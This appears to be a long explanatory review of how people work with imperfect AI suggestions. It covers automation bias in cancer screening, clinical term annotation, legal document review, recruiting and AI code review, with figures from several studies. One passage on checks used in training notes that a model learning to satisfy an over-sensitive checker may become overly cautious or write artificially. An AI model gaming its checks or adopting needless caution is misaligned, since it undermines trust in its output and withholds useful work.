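Kunar also varied the timing of the boxes. In the first experiment, 20 students saw them either at once or on request after giving a first answer. In the second, another 20 saw them either at once or, on every image, after giving a first answer that they could then change.

| | When the boxes appeared | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | At once | 26% |
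| First experiment | On request | 32% |
| Second experiment | At once | 29% |
| Second experiment | After a first unaided search | 21% |

Showing the boxes on request reduced false alarms from 30% to 17% but led to more misses. The students asked for the boxes on only 34% of the images, and did not ask significantly more often when there was a cancer, so they were evidently poor at recognising when they needed help.

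Showing the boxes after a first search gave the fewest misses and did not significantly change false alarms. Kunar recommends this order for clinical use, but it did not significantly improve detection of the cancers that had no box. Most of the reduction in misses came from images with a box in the wrong place.

The students did not search the image again on their second look, which took 0.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.3 seconds for the first. Kunar suspects that a box appearing after they had answered convinced them that they had overlooked something. Some of the extra cancers counted as found may therefore be lucky guesses prompted by a misplaced box. But trust in the boxes should also have caused more false alarms on healthy images with boxes, and Kunar found no such increase.

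A drawback of the second look was that the students missed 11% of the correctly marked cancers, compared with 6% when the boxes appeared at once. Kunar's explanation is that people who have already answered "no cancer" tend to stick to their answer.

#### Does a promised second look spoil the first?

Reviewers may search an image less carefully if they know that software will check it afterwards. Kunar discusses eye-tracking evidence for this from Du-Crow and colleagues, who found that people looked at less of an image before the software's marks appeared than when they searched without any marks. But people detected about as many unmarked targets either way, so the areas they skipped may not have mattered much.

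Kunar answers that searching first still produced the best results. That is a good reason to prefer it to showing the boxes from the start, but it does not show that people's first search was as thorough as it would have been without any software. A legal team that already searches by hand would want to know whether it was before adopting an AI.

Kunar's results may not apply to radiologists. The students were about 19 years old and had practised on only a few examples, and the same four cancers appeared repeatedly. Kunar discarded 14% of the answers in the first experiment as outliers, and many students had responded within a fifth of a second, too fast to have searched the image. One in ten images contained a cancer, far more than in real screening, which may also have made the students' task easier.

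Over-reliance may be partly avoidable. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) found that people who knew about the software's drawbacks depended on it less but still benefited from it.

### Clinicians who added less

People with medical training can also search less when they have suggestions, and may not notice it. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), Levy, Agrawal and colleagues asked 18 clinicians, most of them in their third or fourth year of medical school, to mark every medical term in patients' notes and link it to one of more than 400,000 standard concepts.

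In the first stage, the clinicians marked all the terms themselves. In the second, three of them kept doing so, while the others received notes in which software had already marked 76% of the terms. Those given the marked notes could accept, change or delete each suggestion and add terms the software had left out.

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly suggested terms found or accepted | 89% | over 99% |
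| Unsuggested terms found | 74% | 58% |
| Unsuggested compound terms found | 64% | 31% |
| Average change in unsuggested terms found since the first stage | +4% | −12% |

The figures for the group without suggestions refer to the same terms, which these clinicians had to find themselves.

The loss was greatest for compound terms. All three clinicians without suggestions marked "decompensated CHF", a worsening form of heart failure, but only half of those with suggestions did. The rest may have been satisfied with a mark on part of the phrase.

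The clinicians with suggestions checked them fairly well but looked less hard for what the software had missed. When the software had marked the right words but linked them to the wrong concept, the typical clinician let the mistake through only 17% of the time.

The reviewers also didn't realise they were missing more of the terms the AI hadn't suggested. All of them said that the suggestions made it easier to mark the remaining terms. One clinician reported making sure to check for unmarked parts, but found only 37% of the unsuggested terms, down from 63% of comparable terms in the first stage. The size of the drop was unrelated to how well people had done before. A team therefore cannot rely on asking its reviewers whether they still search properly, or on assigning the work to its best people to prevent the drop.

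A comparison group of three clinicians is very small. Comparing each person with their own earlier work is more convincing, because only one of the people given suggestions found a larger share of the terms the AI didn't suggest than they had before.

#### When suggestions could be worse than none

The suggestions still raised overall recall slightly, from about 85% to about 89%, when calculated with the formula and the rates in the table. The gain on the terms the software marked outweighed the loss on those it left out, but only because it marked three-quarters of all the terms.

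If the same rates held at other thresholds, the two effects would cancel out when the software marked about 62% of the terms. If it marked fewer, clinicians would find more terms by working without suggestions. The rates would probably change with the threshold, so the exact figure isn't reliable, but a conservative policy with low recall could leave a team worse off than having no AI. If the legal reviewer's addition rate fell in the same proportion as the clinicians', the team would lose about three relevant documents under the conservative policy and fewer than one under the over-inclusive policy.

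Levy and colleagues nevertheless recommend favouring precision over recall for suggestions of this kind, because the clinicians kept a third of the marks that the researchers had deliberately placed on the wrong words. A lower threshold would add more wrong marks. The right balance depends on whether a wrong mark or a missing one does more harm in the finished notes.

Unmarked terms are especially harmful if the notes will serve as training data. If neither the software nor the clinician marks a term, the next model learns to treat it as ordinary text.

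### Experienced readers with current AI

Two recent studies used eye tracking to examine how experienced readers search mammograms with current AI. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 breast radiologists read 150 examinations, half of them with cancer, with and without AI. They took about 30 seconds per examination either way, far longer than Kunar's students searched.

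With AI, the radiologists looked at 9.5% of the breast area, down from 11.1%, and spent a second longer on the area of the cancer. They also got better at telling cancers from healthy tissue, with their average score rising from 0.93 to 0.97 on a common measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. They found 87.2% of the cancers with AI and 81.7% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Looking at less of the image is therefore not harmful in itself, provided the AI directs attention to the right places. The Radiological Society of North America reports that the team is now testing whether radiologists should see the AI's information immediately or on request.

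*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) concentrated on cases where the AI was wrong. Ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with it. The software marked regions that scored at least 10 out of 100. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed.

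The readers typically found 71% of those 14 cancers without AI and 39% with it. They also made slightly fewer eye fixations per second on these cases when they had AI. Detection fell even though any memory of the first reading should have helped them in the second, and the AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, which gave them good reason to doubt it. But on healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers did better with AI, answering correctly 39% of the time compared with 21% without it.

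The 32-point drop is large, though it is based on only 14 cancers. Its effect on overall detection depends on how many cancers the AI leaves unmarked. If the AI leaves 10% unmarked, the drop lowers overall detection by 3.2 points, and readers can offset this by finding about 3.6 points more of the marked cancers. If a higher threshold leaves 30% unmarked and the drop stays the same, they need to find nearly 14 points more. Taib and colleagues conclude that developers should consider this effect when setting thresholds.

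AI marks sometimes make experts search more. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with simulated AI boxes and later without them. When the box was in the right place, they spent about five seconds longer on the image and looked at more of the lungs than they did without it.

The three radiologists differed widely on the 12 images that contained a growth but no box. Two of them found slightly more of these growths in the session with boxes than in the session without them (eight versus seven, and seven versus five). The third found only two in the session with boxes but eight in the session without them. This radiologist was also the fastest and agreed with the software on 95% of all images. The session without boxes came second, so practice might explain some of the third radiologist's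 improvement, but the other two did not improve.

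## Wrong suggestions accepted and correct ones rejected

A reviewer who checks every suggestion can still misjudge some. Accepting a wrong suggestion, which researchers call a commission error, puts an irrelevant document into the legal team's final set. Rejecting a correct one leaves out a relevant document.

The number of false suggestions accepted depends on how many the AI makes and how readily the reviewer believes them. Suppose the reviewer is wary of the over-inclusive AI, because half its suggestions are wrong, and accepts only 5% of its 96 false suggestions, or about five. The same reviewer trusts the conservative AI and accepts 30% of its eight false suggestions, or about two. The reviewer would have to accept 60% of those eight to make as many wrong acceptances as with the over-inclusive AI.

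Those eight false suggestions are also on the longer list, because lowering the threshold only adds suggestions. They are the AI's most confident mistakes, and may well be the most convincing to a person too. A reviewer who judged each document the same way under both policies would accept at least as many wrong documents from the longer list, so the over-inclusive policy can leave fewer only if the long list makes the reviewer more sceptical.

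Scepticism can also lead reviewers to reject correct suggestions, however. A reviewer who rejects 5% of correct suggestions loses about five relevant documents under the over-inclusive policy and four under the conservative one. If doubts about the longer list raise that share to 15%, the reviewer loses 14 documents under the over-inclusive policy.

### When rejecting takes more work

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured both errors in an experiment with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions in a certain year, "according to the AI", and the worker had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had in fact prepared the figures themselves to control the mistakes.

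The experiment varied three things independently. Half the workers had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to reject it. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half the workers could also win a £0.75 bonus by finishing among the most accurate 10%. Only the other seven tables counted towards the results. Three of their seven suggestions were correct, a precision of 43%, which is slightly below that of the over-inclusive AI in the running example.

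Workers who had to enter the right figure when they rejected a suggestion accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because accepting saved them the effort. But they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), though the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics and the time they took.

Beck and colleagues emphasise the wrong suggestions that workers accepted. In signal detection terms, however, the extra work of correcting rejected suggestions seems mainly to have shifted the workers' criterion towards accepting, without making them worse at telling right from wrong. Whether this shift helps depends on the AI's precision. If the legal reviewer became five percentage points more likely to accept any suggestion, they would accept about five more relevant documents and five more wrong ones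 under the over-inclusive policy, compared with about four more relevant documents and less than one more wrong one under the conservative policy. Making people correct what they reject is therefore riskier with a long list. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones.

Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three suggestions made a meaningful difference. This is a problem for the over-inclusive policy if that policy depends on reviewers becoming sceptical when they see many mistakes. But three tables may be too few to change anyone's mind, and the workers may already have had firm opinions about AI.

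About 1,230 of the workers had answered questions about AI at least a week earlier. Those with a less favourable view of it accepted fewer wrong suggestions, rejected more correct ones, and were more accurate overall. But suspicion helped because four out of seven suggestions were wrong. If 90% had been correct, the same workers might have done worse than those with a more favourable view.

The kind of mistake affected how often workers caught it much more than any of the three treatments did. Workers caught 82% of wrong suggestions with an error such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those with a figure from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% when they had to apply the definitions shown on the screen. One correct suggestion was even harder to judge, because it required knowing two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of workers accepted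 it, and the rest rejected it.

### Recruiters with a better or worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that people have less reason to make an effort as an AI improves, so a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions. To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software job. They had to choose whom to interview based only on the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international skills survey, which included each person's actual maths score.

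One group of recruiters had no AI. The others had an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and their instructions included its accuracy. The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback after each decision, and the other 32 counted. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check and adjusted the following results for the recruiters' characteristics.

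| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |
| Accuracy score that includes confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 |

The recruiters with the better AI followed it more often and spent about 11 seconds less on each application. The evidence that this made their decisions worse is weak. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52), and the difference in the score that includes confidence was borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

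The instructions also differed in wording, not just in percentages. Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that they described the better AI as performing "very well" with "a few" mistakes and the worse one as performing "well" with "some" mistakes. The wording may have influenced the recruiters more than the percentages did. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the difference in time and effort.

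Collins also notes that the better AI would have made 85% of decisions correctly on its own, about 11 percentage points more than the recruiters who used it. Each decision was yes or no, so overturning a wrong recommendation always produced a correct decision. For every 100 applicants, these recruiters must therefore have overturned about 11 more correct recommendations than wrong ones. Of the roughly 26 recommendations they overturned, about 18 were correct and 8 were wrong, so they accepted about 7 of the AI's 15 wrong recommendations.

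By this estimate, rejecting correct recommendations caused more than twice as many mistakes as accepting wrong ones, which is not what one would expect from recruiters who had stopped paying attention. The estimate is rough. The same calculation for the 75% accurate AI implies that recruiters caught about 24 of every 25 wrong recommendations, which is implausible for people who were right only 72% of the time without help. But the 11-point loss with the better AI does not depend on how often the recruiters followed it.

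The experiment shows that reviewers can lose a lot of accuracy by overruling an AI that is better than they are. It can't show whether a long list of suggestions is better than a short one, because it varied the AI's quality, not its threshold, and each AI gave a recommendation on every applicant.

### Correct links thrown out

The students who traced software requirements to tests also rejected correct suggestions, and their final recall was about the same whichever list they started with. The averages that Dekhtyar and colleagues published roughly show what was on the lists before and after vetting. There were 23 true links to find.

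| | Started with low precision, high recall | Started with high precision, low recall |
|---|---|---|
| Correct links on the starting list | 17 | 7 |
| False links on the starting list | 35 | 2 |
| Correct links on the final list | 14 | 12 |
| False links on the final list | 12 | 8 |

The long starting list resembles the output of an over-inclusive AI, and the short one that of a conservative AI. Students given the long list started with ten more correct links than those given the short list but finished with only two more, and they still had about four more false links. Final precision differed significantly among the study's four groups, but final recall did not.

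The false links on the two final lists also had different origins. The short starting list had only about two false links, so students must have added at least six of the eight on its final version themselves. Reviewers can also make mistakes when they search for missing items, and a conservative policy requires more searching.

Both groups ended up with lists of similar length, about 26 and 20 links. *Automated Requirements Traceability* (Cuddeback, 2010) had described this convergence after the first 33 participants, whose final lists all tended towards the same region of precision and recall. Dekhtyar and colleagues noticed that the students seemed to have a good sense of how many true links there were. If some of them trimmed a list of 52 until it looked about the right length, instead of judging each link, they would have thrown out correct links along with false ones. This would explain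 the convergence, but the researchers didn't test it.

Experience with software engineering or tracing made no significant difference to the 84 students' results. None of them found exactly the right set of links, but every true link was found by at least one of them. A second reviewer might therefore recover some of the links the first one rejected, although a follow-up study found that students often accepted the same false links.

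In another follow-up, *Second-Guessing in Tracing Tasks Considered Harmful?*, Chitre, Hayes and Dekhtyar recorded what students did on screen. Students tended to be wrong when they took unusually long over a link or reversed an earlier decision, but there were too few participants for statistical significance. Difficult links probably take longer to judge, so hurrying people might not help.

Chitre and colleagues then tested pop-up warnings against both habits. Nine students with the warnings finished with an average recall of 96%, compared with 77.6% for five students without them, and took seven minutes longer. The result is hard to trust. Everyone supposedly started from the same list, and the reported gains were 1.2 true links with warnings and 1.6 without, so the final lists could not differ by about four true links. More students had also dropped out of the group without warnings.

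A better starting list may still help in other circumstances. Borg and Pfahl (2011), in *Do Better IR Tools Improve the Accuracy of Engineers’ Traceability Recovery?*, gave eight software researchers 45 minutes to find the links for 12 requirements from a NASA project. Each had a printed list of candidates from one of two tools. For the first ten suggestions, the better tool had 50% higher recall and 60% higher precision. The experiment was too small to show that the groups differed or that they were practically equal, but the difference in the groups' precision was large enough to matter in practice if it was real.

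### Lawyers who overrule the software

This problem led to a public dispute in the legal field. In large lawsuits, lawyers often use predictive coding, software that learns from their earlier decisions which documents are relevant. They can hand over everything the software selects or have people check the selection first. In 2020, a group of lawyers and consultants reported that checking had greatly improved precision and slightly reduced recall in a real case with millions of documents.

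*Reaffirming the Superiority of Human Attorneys in Legal Document Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021) showed that the figures were wrong and gave better estimates. The original group replied in *Humans Against the Machines* (Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues, 2021), which used fuller data to correct the figures again.

| | Original report | Grossman and Cormack's estimate | Corrected figures |
|---|---|---|---|
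| Precision before checking | 80.7% | 80.7% | 77.8% |
| Precision after checking | 96.4% | 89.3% | 86.0% |
| Recall before checking | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Recall after checking | 72.3% | 71.7% | 71.6% |

The corrected figures come from a sample of 1,602 documents that the software had selected and ordinary reviewers had checked. Experts then judged the same documents without seeing the reviewers' decisions. They considered 1,247 relevant and 355 irrelevant. The reviewers had rejected 57 of the relevant documents, or 4.6%, and accepted 194 of the irrelevant ones, or 55%.

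The working reviewers in this real case therefore accepted 95% of correct suggestions, the same as in the running example. They also accepted more than half of the false ones, compared with the one in ten assumed there. If the reviewer in the example accepted 55% of false suggestions, the conservative policy would leave about four wrong documents in the final set and the over-inclusive policy about 52. The over-inclusive figure would probably be lower in practice, because low-scoring documents should be easier to reject and a reviewer who knows that half the list is wrong should be more careful.

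Both sides agree that checking raised precision and lowered recall. Grossman and Cormack call this an "unremarkable" trade-off and object that a single case without confidence intervals cannot establish that human review is superior. Keeling and colleagues reply that checking kept hundreds of thousands of irrelevant documents, some possibly confidential, from going to the opposing party. They also point out that F1 rose from 0.764 to 0.782.

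In the sample, reviewers removed 161 irrelevant documents and 57 relevant ones, a ratio of nearly three to one. Whether that improved the list depends on how much harm each kind of error does. By a weighted F score, the list was better before review if β is above about 1.4. It would be more useful to compare review with raising the software's threshold, which also increases precision and lowers recall but takes no reviewing time. Neither side reports what precision the software alone would have had at a recall of 71.6%.

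### What a later check can find

A wrong suggestion that the reviewer accepted is in the final set, where anyone who uses the set may notice it. A correct suggestion that the reviewer rejected is among the rejected documents, if the software keeps a record of them. Otherwise, it is as hard to find as a relevant document that the AI never suggested.

Lawyers commonly estimate how much they have missed by sampling at random from the documents they don't intend to hand over. Keeling and colleagues used such a sample to estimate a recall of 92.7% for the complete set of documents handed over in their case. Recall was that high partly because the team also handed over low-scoring attachments and emails that belonged with selected documents. But the sample seems to have covered only documents below the software's cut-off. If so, it could not have included relevant documents that the software selected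 and the reviewers rejected. At the error rate in the smaller sample, there could have been up to about 118,000 such documents.

Having two people review the same suggestions doesn't solve the problem either if both make the same mistakes. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between reviewers who saw the same suggestions can make their work look better than it is. In their experiment, if one worker rejected the correct figure for purchased electricity, a second would usually have rejected it too.

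The table below applies this to the running example. The reviewer accepts 5% of false suggestions under the over-inclusive policy and 30% under the conservative one. Under both policies, the reviewer rejects 5% of correct suggestions and finds half of the relevant documents that the AI did not suggest.

| Remaining error | Over-inclusive policy | Conservative policy | Visibility to a later check |
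|---|---|---|---|
| False suggestion accepted | 5 among 98 documents in the final set | 2 among 85 documents in the final set | High, though a convincing mistake may also fool the second reader |
| Correct suggestion rejected | 5 among 96 rejected suggestions | 4 among 9 rejected suggestions | High if the software keeps rejected suggestions, otherwise very low |
| Unsuggested item missed | 2 among 806 unmarked documents | 14 among 906 unmarked documents | Low, because someone has to sample or search the unmarked documents |
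| Wrong item added by the reviewer | Probably few, since the reviewer adds little | Probably more, since the reviewer adds more | High if the software records who added each item |

At 20 seconds per document, a second reviewer could reread all the rejected suggestions in three minutes under the conservative policy and might recover four relevant documents. Under the over-inclusive policy, rereading them would take 32 minutes and might recover five. The 14 documents missed under the conservative policy are harder to recover. A random sample of 100 unmarked documents would contain only one or two of them on average, so the team could learn that documents were missed but not find the rest.

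## When reviewers can ignore the tool: code review and user acceptance

The legal team's reviewer has to go through the AI's list because the lawsuit requires it, but a programmer can usually ignore an AI code reviewer's comments or switch the tool off. If nobody uses the tool, it adds nothing to the team's recall, however many true items it could have found.

We can add this to the formula for team recall. Let *u* be the share of the work for which people use the tool:

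Team recall = u × recall with the tool + (1 − u) × recall without it

Suppose the legal reviewer finds half of the relevant documents without AI. With the AI, and without overload, team recall is 93.2% under the over-inclusive policy and 82.4% under the conservative one. If the reviewer always uses the conservative AI, the over-inclusive policy gives higher team recall only while *u* is above 75%. If the reviewer stops using the over-inclusive list halfway through the collection, team recall falls to 71.6%.

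Berry's argument for over-inclusive tools leaves out tools that people can abandon. Code review is a good place to study them. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues check before it becomes part of the program. An AI reviewer comments on particular lines, and the programmer decides what to do about each comment.

### CriticGPT: longer reviews and more invented bugs

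OpenAI first studied the trade-off with contractors whose job was to assess every comment. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques of code. To train it, contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, then rated critiques of that code. They noted whether each critique covered all the serious problems and whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints ("nitpicks").

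Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. The researchers controlled the balance with a search. For each piece of code, the system generated 28 samples, forcing the model to quote passages and comment on them, and picked the critique with the highest value of

Predicted rating + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus favours longer critiques. The bonus therefore serves the same purpose as a confidence threshold, and the user can change it without retraining the model. At the usual setting, critiques contained comments on four passages on average.

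To test people and AI together, the researchers gave contractors a critique that CriticGPT had written and let them edit it. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. They often deleted comments or left them unchanged, but seldom added any.

Contractors working with CriticGPT covered all the serious problems much more often than contractors working alone, and about as often as CriticGPT alone. These teams' critiques contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, but more than those of unaided contractors. CriticGPT alone did not match the teams' combination of coverage and accuracy at any setting of the bonus.

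This supports Berry's view that people can remove false suggestions without losing many correct ones, at least when they have 50 minutes for a short piece of code. We can't tell from it how many comments to show. McAleese and colleagues write that finding the best setting would have been too expensive, because they would have had to collect separate training data for each one.

### OpenAI's deployed reviewer

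OpenAI's next code reviewer had to work for programmers who could ignore it. Trębacz and colleagues report that CriticGPT influenced its design but was not suitable for everyday use, partly because it was built for simpler tasks. They argue that safeguards often fail because people find them too slow or too noisy and stop using them. They therefore accepted somewhat lower recall in return for fewer false alarms, and wanted the reviewer to post a finding only if its expected benefit outweighed the effort of checking it and the harm of a false alarm. By that rule, even a correct comment, such as one about a typo in a researcher's private notebook, may not be worth posting.

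By October 2025, the system was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. Authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments, and over 80% of reactions to comments were positive.

Programmers use the tool and often find it helpful, but it is less clear whether they would have abandoned a noisier version. Trębacz and colleagues call their balance between precision and recall "an opinionated guess" and don't report how many people kept using the reviewer at different settings. Their claim that programmers would abandon a noisier tool is plausible, but it rests on their experience with the product rather than a published comparison.

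#### Why more context improved both measures

Most earlier AI reviewers saw only the changed lines, sometimes with a few lines around them. This can cause both missed bugs and false alarms. Suppose a programmer changes a function so that it sometimes returns an empty result. A reviewer that sees only the change will miss the bug if another file can't handle an empty result, and may raise a false alarm if that file already checks for one. Reading the whole repository (all the program's files) can prevent both errors. Running the code also helps, because the reviewer can test a suspicion before posting it.

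Trębacz and colleagues asked experienced software engineers to rate AI comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. Given only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the repository and the ability to run code, it caught more of the critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training the model specifically for code review improved the results further. OpenAI therefore had to give up less recall to reach a given level of precision.

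In a test on bugs that people had already confirmed, the AI reviewer found a large share of the serious ones even with a small computing budget. A larger budget mostly reduced false alarms.

#### Why checks used in training can be over-sensitive

OpenAI also uses automated checks while it trains models to write code. For those checks, Trębacz and colleagues prioritize catching mistakes over avoiding false alarms. No programmer has to read each result, so false alarms don't take up anyone's attention, and the model in training can't switch the check off. The checks can also use extra information about the task, whereas the deployed reviewer often has to infer what a programmer intended.

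False alarms still do harm in training, because a model that learns to satisfy an over-sensitive check may become too cautious or write in an artificial style. Trębacz and colleagues therefore treat the two kinds of checker as separate tasks and warn that a single checker might do both badly.

### What the share of accepted comments leaves out

The 52.7% figure is closer to a measure of precision than of recall, because it doesn't count the bugs the AI reviewer missed. If a code change has ten bugs and an AI reports only one, which the change's author fixes, the author has acted on 100% of its comments but nine bugs remain. If another AI reports eight of the bugs and eight false alarms, and the author fixes those eight bugs, the author has acted on only half of its comments but two bugs remain.

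The evidence about missed bugs is thin. Trębacz and colleagues have seen fewer changes that needed a later bug fix, but they give no numbers. The test on confirmed bugs can't measure how many bugs both people and the AI overlooked. OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by the company's coding agent. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people. These percentages don't measure how many bugs were in the other 64% of the agent's pull requests.

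A programmer may still take no comments as proof that the code is safe. In a talk on the same work, Trębacz said that people were already starting to rely on the reviewer this way.

Authors also ignore some comments that are correct. Trębacz recalled several comments on her own code that a programmer in a hurry would have dismissed because they looked wrong. She found that each was right only after an hour of investigation.

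### Figures from other developers

Several companies and researchers published figures on AI code review in 2026, but they counted different things. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari et al., 2026) studied 54,713 comments in 341 open-source Python projects and counted how often someone marked the discussion of a comment as resolved. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang et al., 2026) classified developers' replies to CodeRabbit, a popular AI reviewer. *State of AI Code Review 2026*, a report by the vendor Kodus on its own product, counted suggestions that became code.

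Three more figures come from inside companies. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites one from Beko, an appliance maker. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) cites one for AutoCommenter, which checks code against Google's written guidelines. *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?*, from the software company Atlassian, gives one for the company's own review tool.

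| AI reviewer | What counts as success | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reviewer, OpenAI's own figure | The author changed the code | 52.7% |
| GitHub Copilot, open-source projects | Someone marked the discussion as resolved | 72.9% |
| Cursor, open-source projects | Someone marked the discussion as resolved | 67.2% |
| OpenAI's Codex, open-source projects | Someone marked the discussion as resolved | 54.8% |
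| Reviewer at Beko | The comment was resolved | 73.8% |
| Google's AutoCommenter | The comment was resolved | about 40% |
| Atlassian's Rovo Dev, three common types of comment | A code change resolved the comment | 36–43% |
| CodeRabbit, comments with a reply | The reply accepted the comment | 36.4% |
| Kodus | The suggestion became code | 33% |

This table is not a sound basis for ranking the products. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* points out that closing a discussion does not prove that anyone fixed the problem. Developers also accept comments without marking them as resolved, which Cynthia and colleagues found in 114 of the 470 unresolved discussions they read.

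Codex has the lowest rate of the three tools in the open-source projects, although OpenAI designed its reviewer to avoid false alarms. One possible reason is that the tools comment on different things. About 89% of the resolved Codex comments were about functional defects, meaning missing or faulty behaviour, compared with 18% for Copilot. Many of Copilot's resolved comments were about documentation or alternative ways of writing the code. A developer can probably resolve a comment about documentation faster than one about a defect, so the more useful reviewer could have the lower rate.

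Only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments in the open-source projects (7%) received a reply. Developers were more likely to act on a comment if it included a code change they could apply directly, and less likely if it was long and complex.

#### Correct comments that nobody wants

Developers replied to only 31,073 of CodeRabbit's 332,693 comments, about 9%. Of the comments they replied to, they accepted 36.4%, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%. The rejection rate for all comments could well be lower, because a developer who agrees with a comment may just fix the code without replying.

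Lin and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to sort the rejections by reason, after checking it against their own judgements on a sample.

| Reason for rejection | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| The problem did not exist | 43.3% |
| The developer had chosen the weaker solution on purpose | 23.7% |
| The developer preferred another style | 18.3% |
| The comment went beyond the purpose of the change | 10.0% |
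| Someone had already dealt with the problem | 4.7% |

In one case, CodeRabbit flagged a risk that a program would keep loading pages forever. The developer replied that this could not happen because the server determined whether there was another page. In another case, CodeRabbit correctly flagged a function that did not handle errors, but the developer was building a prototype and had deliberately left out error handling.

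CodeRabbit's precision on these comments depends on what we count as correct. It is 36% if we count only accepted comments, but about 67% if we also count those that developers discussed and those they rejected because of a deliberate choice or a preference. Some unwanted comments are correct, and raising the confidence threshold won't remove them.

The share of accepted comments rose by about half a percentage point a month between September 2023 and September 2025. Kodus reports a faster rise, from 25% to 48% in eight months. Such a rise could come from better comments or from leaving out the kinds of comment developers seldom act on.

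Atlassian's *developer productivity improved with rovo dev* describes a filter that the company trained on past comments to predict which ones would lead to a code change, which should reduce the number of unhelpful comments. However, developers were less likely to resolve design comments within the same pull request, because these often need broader changes or more discussion. A filter trained this way may learn to hide design comments even when they are right.

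#### Spending computer time instead of attention

Anthropic's Code Review runs several AI agents on each pull request to look for bugs in parallel, then check each one to filter out false alarms. A review takes about 20 minutes and generally costs $15 to $25. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), the share of the company's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced the system. Comments appeared on 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and on 31% of changes under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5.

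Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. This is impressive if they assessed every finding, but Anthropic doesn't report how many they assessed. *HalluJudge* (2026), a paper on detecting faulty comments from Atlassian's reviewer, cites earlier work in which only about 5% of comments received explicit feedback. If engineers at Anthropic also rated about 5% of findings, a figure just under 1% could mean that they rejected nearly a fifth of the findings they rated. In *HalluJudge*'s own data, 370 of the 557 comments that received a reaction (66%) received an approving one.

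If the low error rate is right, extra computing has let Anthropic post many comments without wasting much of its engineers' time. The figures don't include missed bugs, so we can't tell from them how much the filtering reduces recall.

### Users who preferred the detector that found too much

People do not always prefer a conservative tool. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, tested an email program that highlighted sentences that seemed to contain a meeting request. Clicking a highlight opened a shortcut for adding the meeting to the user's calendar. If the program missed a request, the user had to notice it and enter the date and time by hand.

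The researchers recruited 400 people online and analysed the answers of the 325 who passed attention checks. Each person handled 20 emails with one of two versions of the program. Both versions classified 10 of the 20 emails correctly, but one version's errors were mostly false detections and the other's were mostly missed requests.

| | Over-detecting version | Cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| Requests correctly highlighted | 5 | 5 |
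| False highlights | 8 | 2 |
| Requests missed | 2 | 8 |
| Other emails correctly left alone | 5 | 5 |
| Precision | 38.5% | 71.4% |
| Recall | 71.4% | 38.5% |
| Perceived accuracy (11-point scale) | 7.09 | 5.75 |
| Acceptance (1 to 7) | 5.65 | 5.12 |

People thought the over-detecting version was more accurate and were more willing to use it, although Kocielnik and colleagues, like many practitioners, had expected them to prefer the cautious version. The researchers attribute this preference to the effort of recovering from each kind of error. A user can ignore a false highlight at a glance, but after a missed request they have to read more carefully and schedule manually.

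However, the two groups didn't have the same amount of work. The counts imply that the emails contained seven meeting requests in the over-detecting condition and 13 in the cautious one. People with the cautious version therefore had to schedule eight meetings by hand, and the others two. The extra manual work fits the explanation about the effort of recovering from errors, but the groups also had different emails. In a real choice of threshold, both versions would process the same emails, and the over-detecting one would find more of the requests.

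The acceptance score averages answers to five questions, such as whether participants would use the program if it were available and whether it was annoying. Participants had used it for only about five minutes, as part of a paid task. The study did not follow them afterwards, and eight false highlights in 20 emails may become more irritating after a month.

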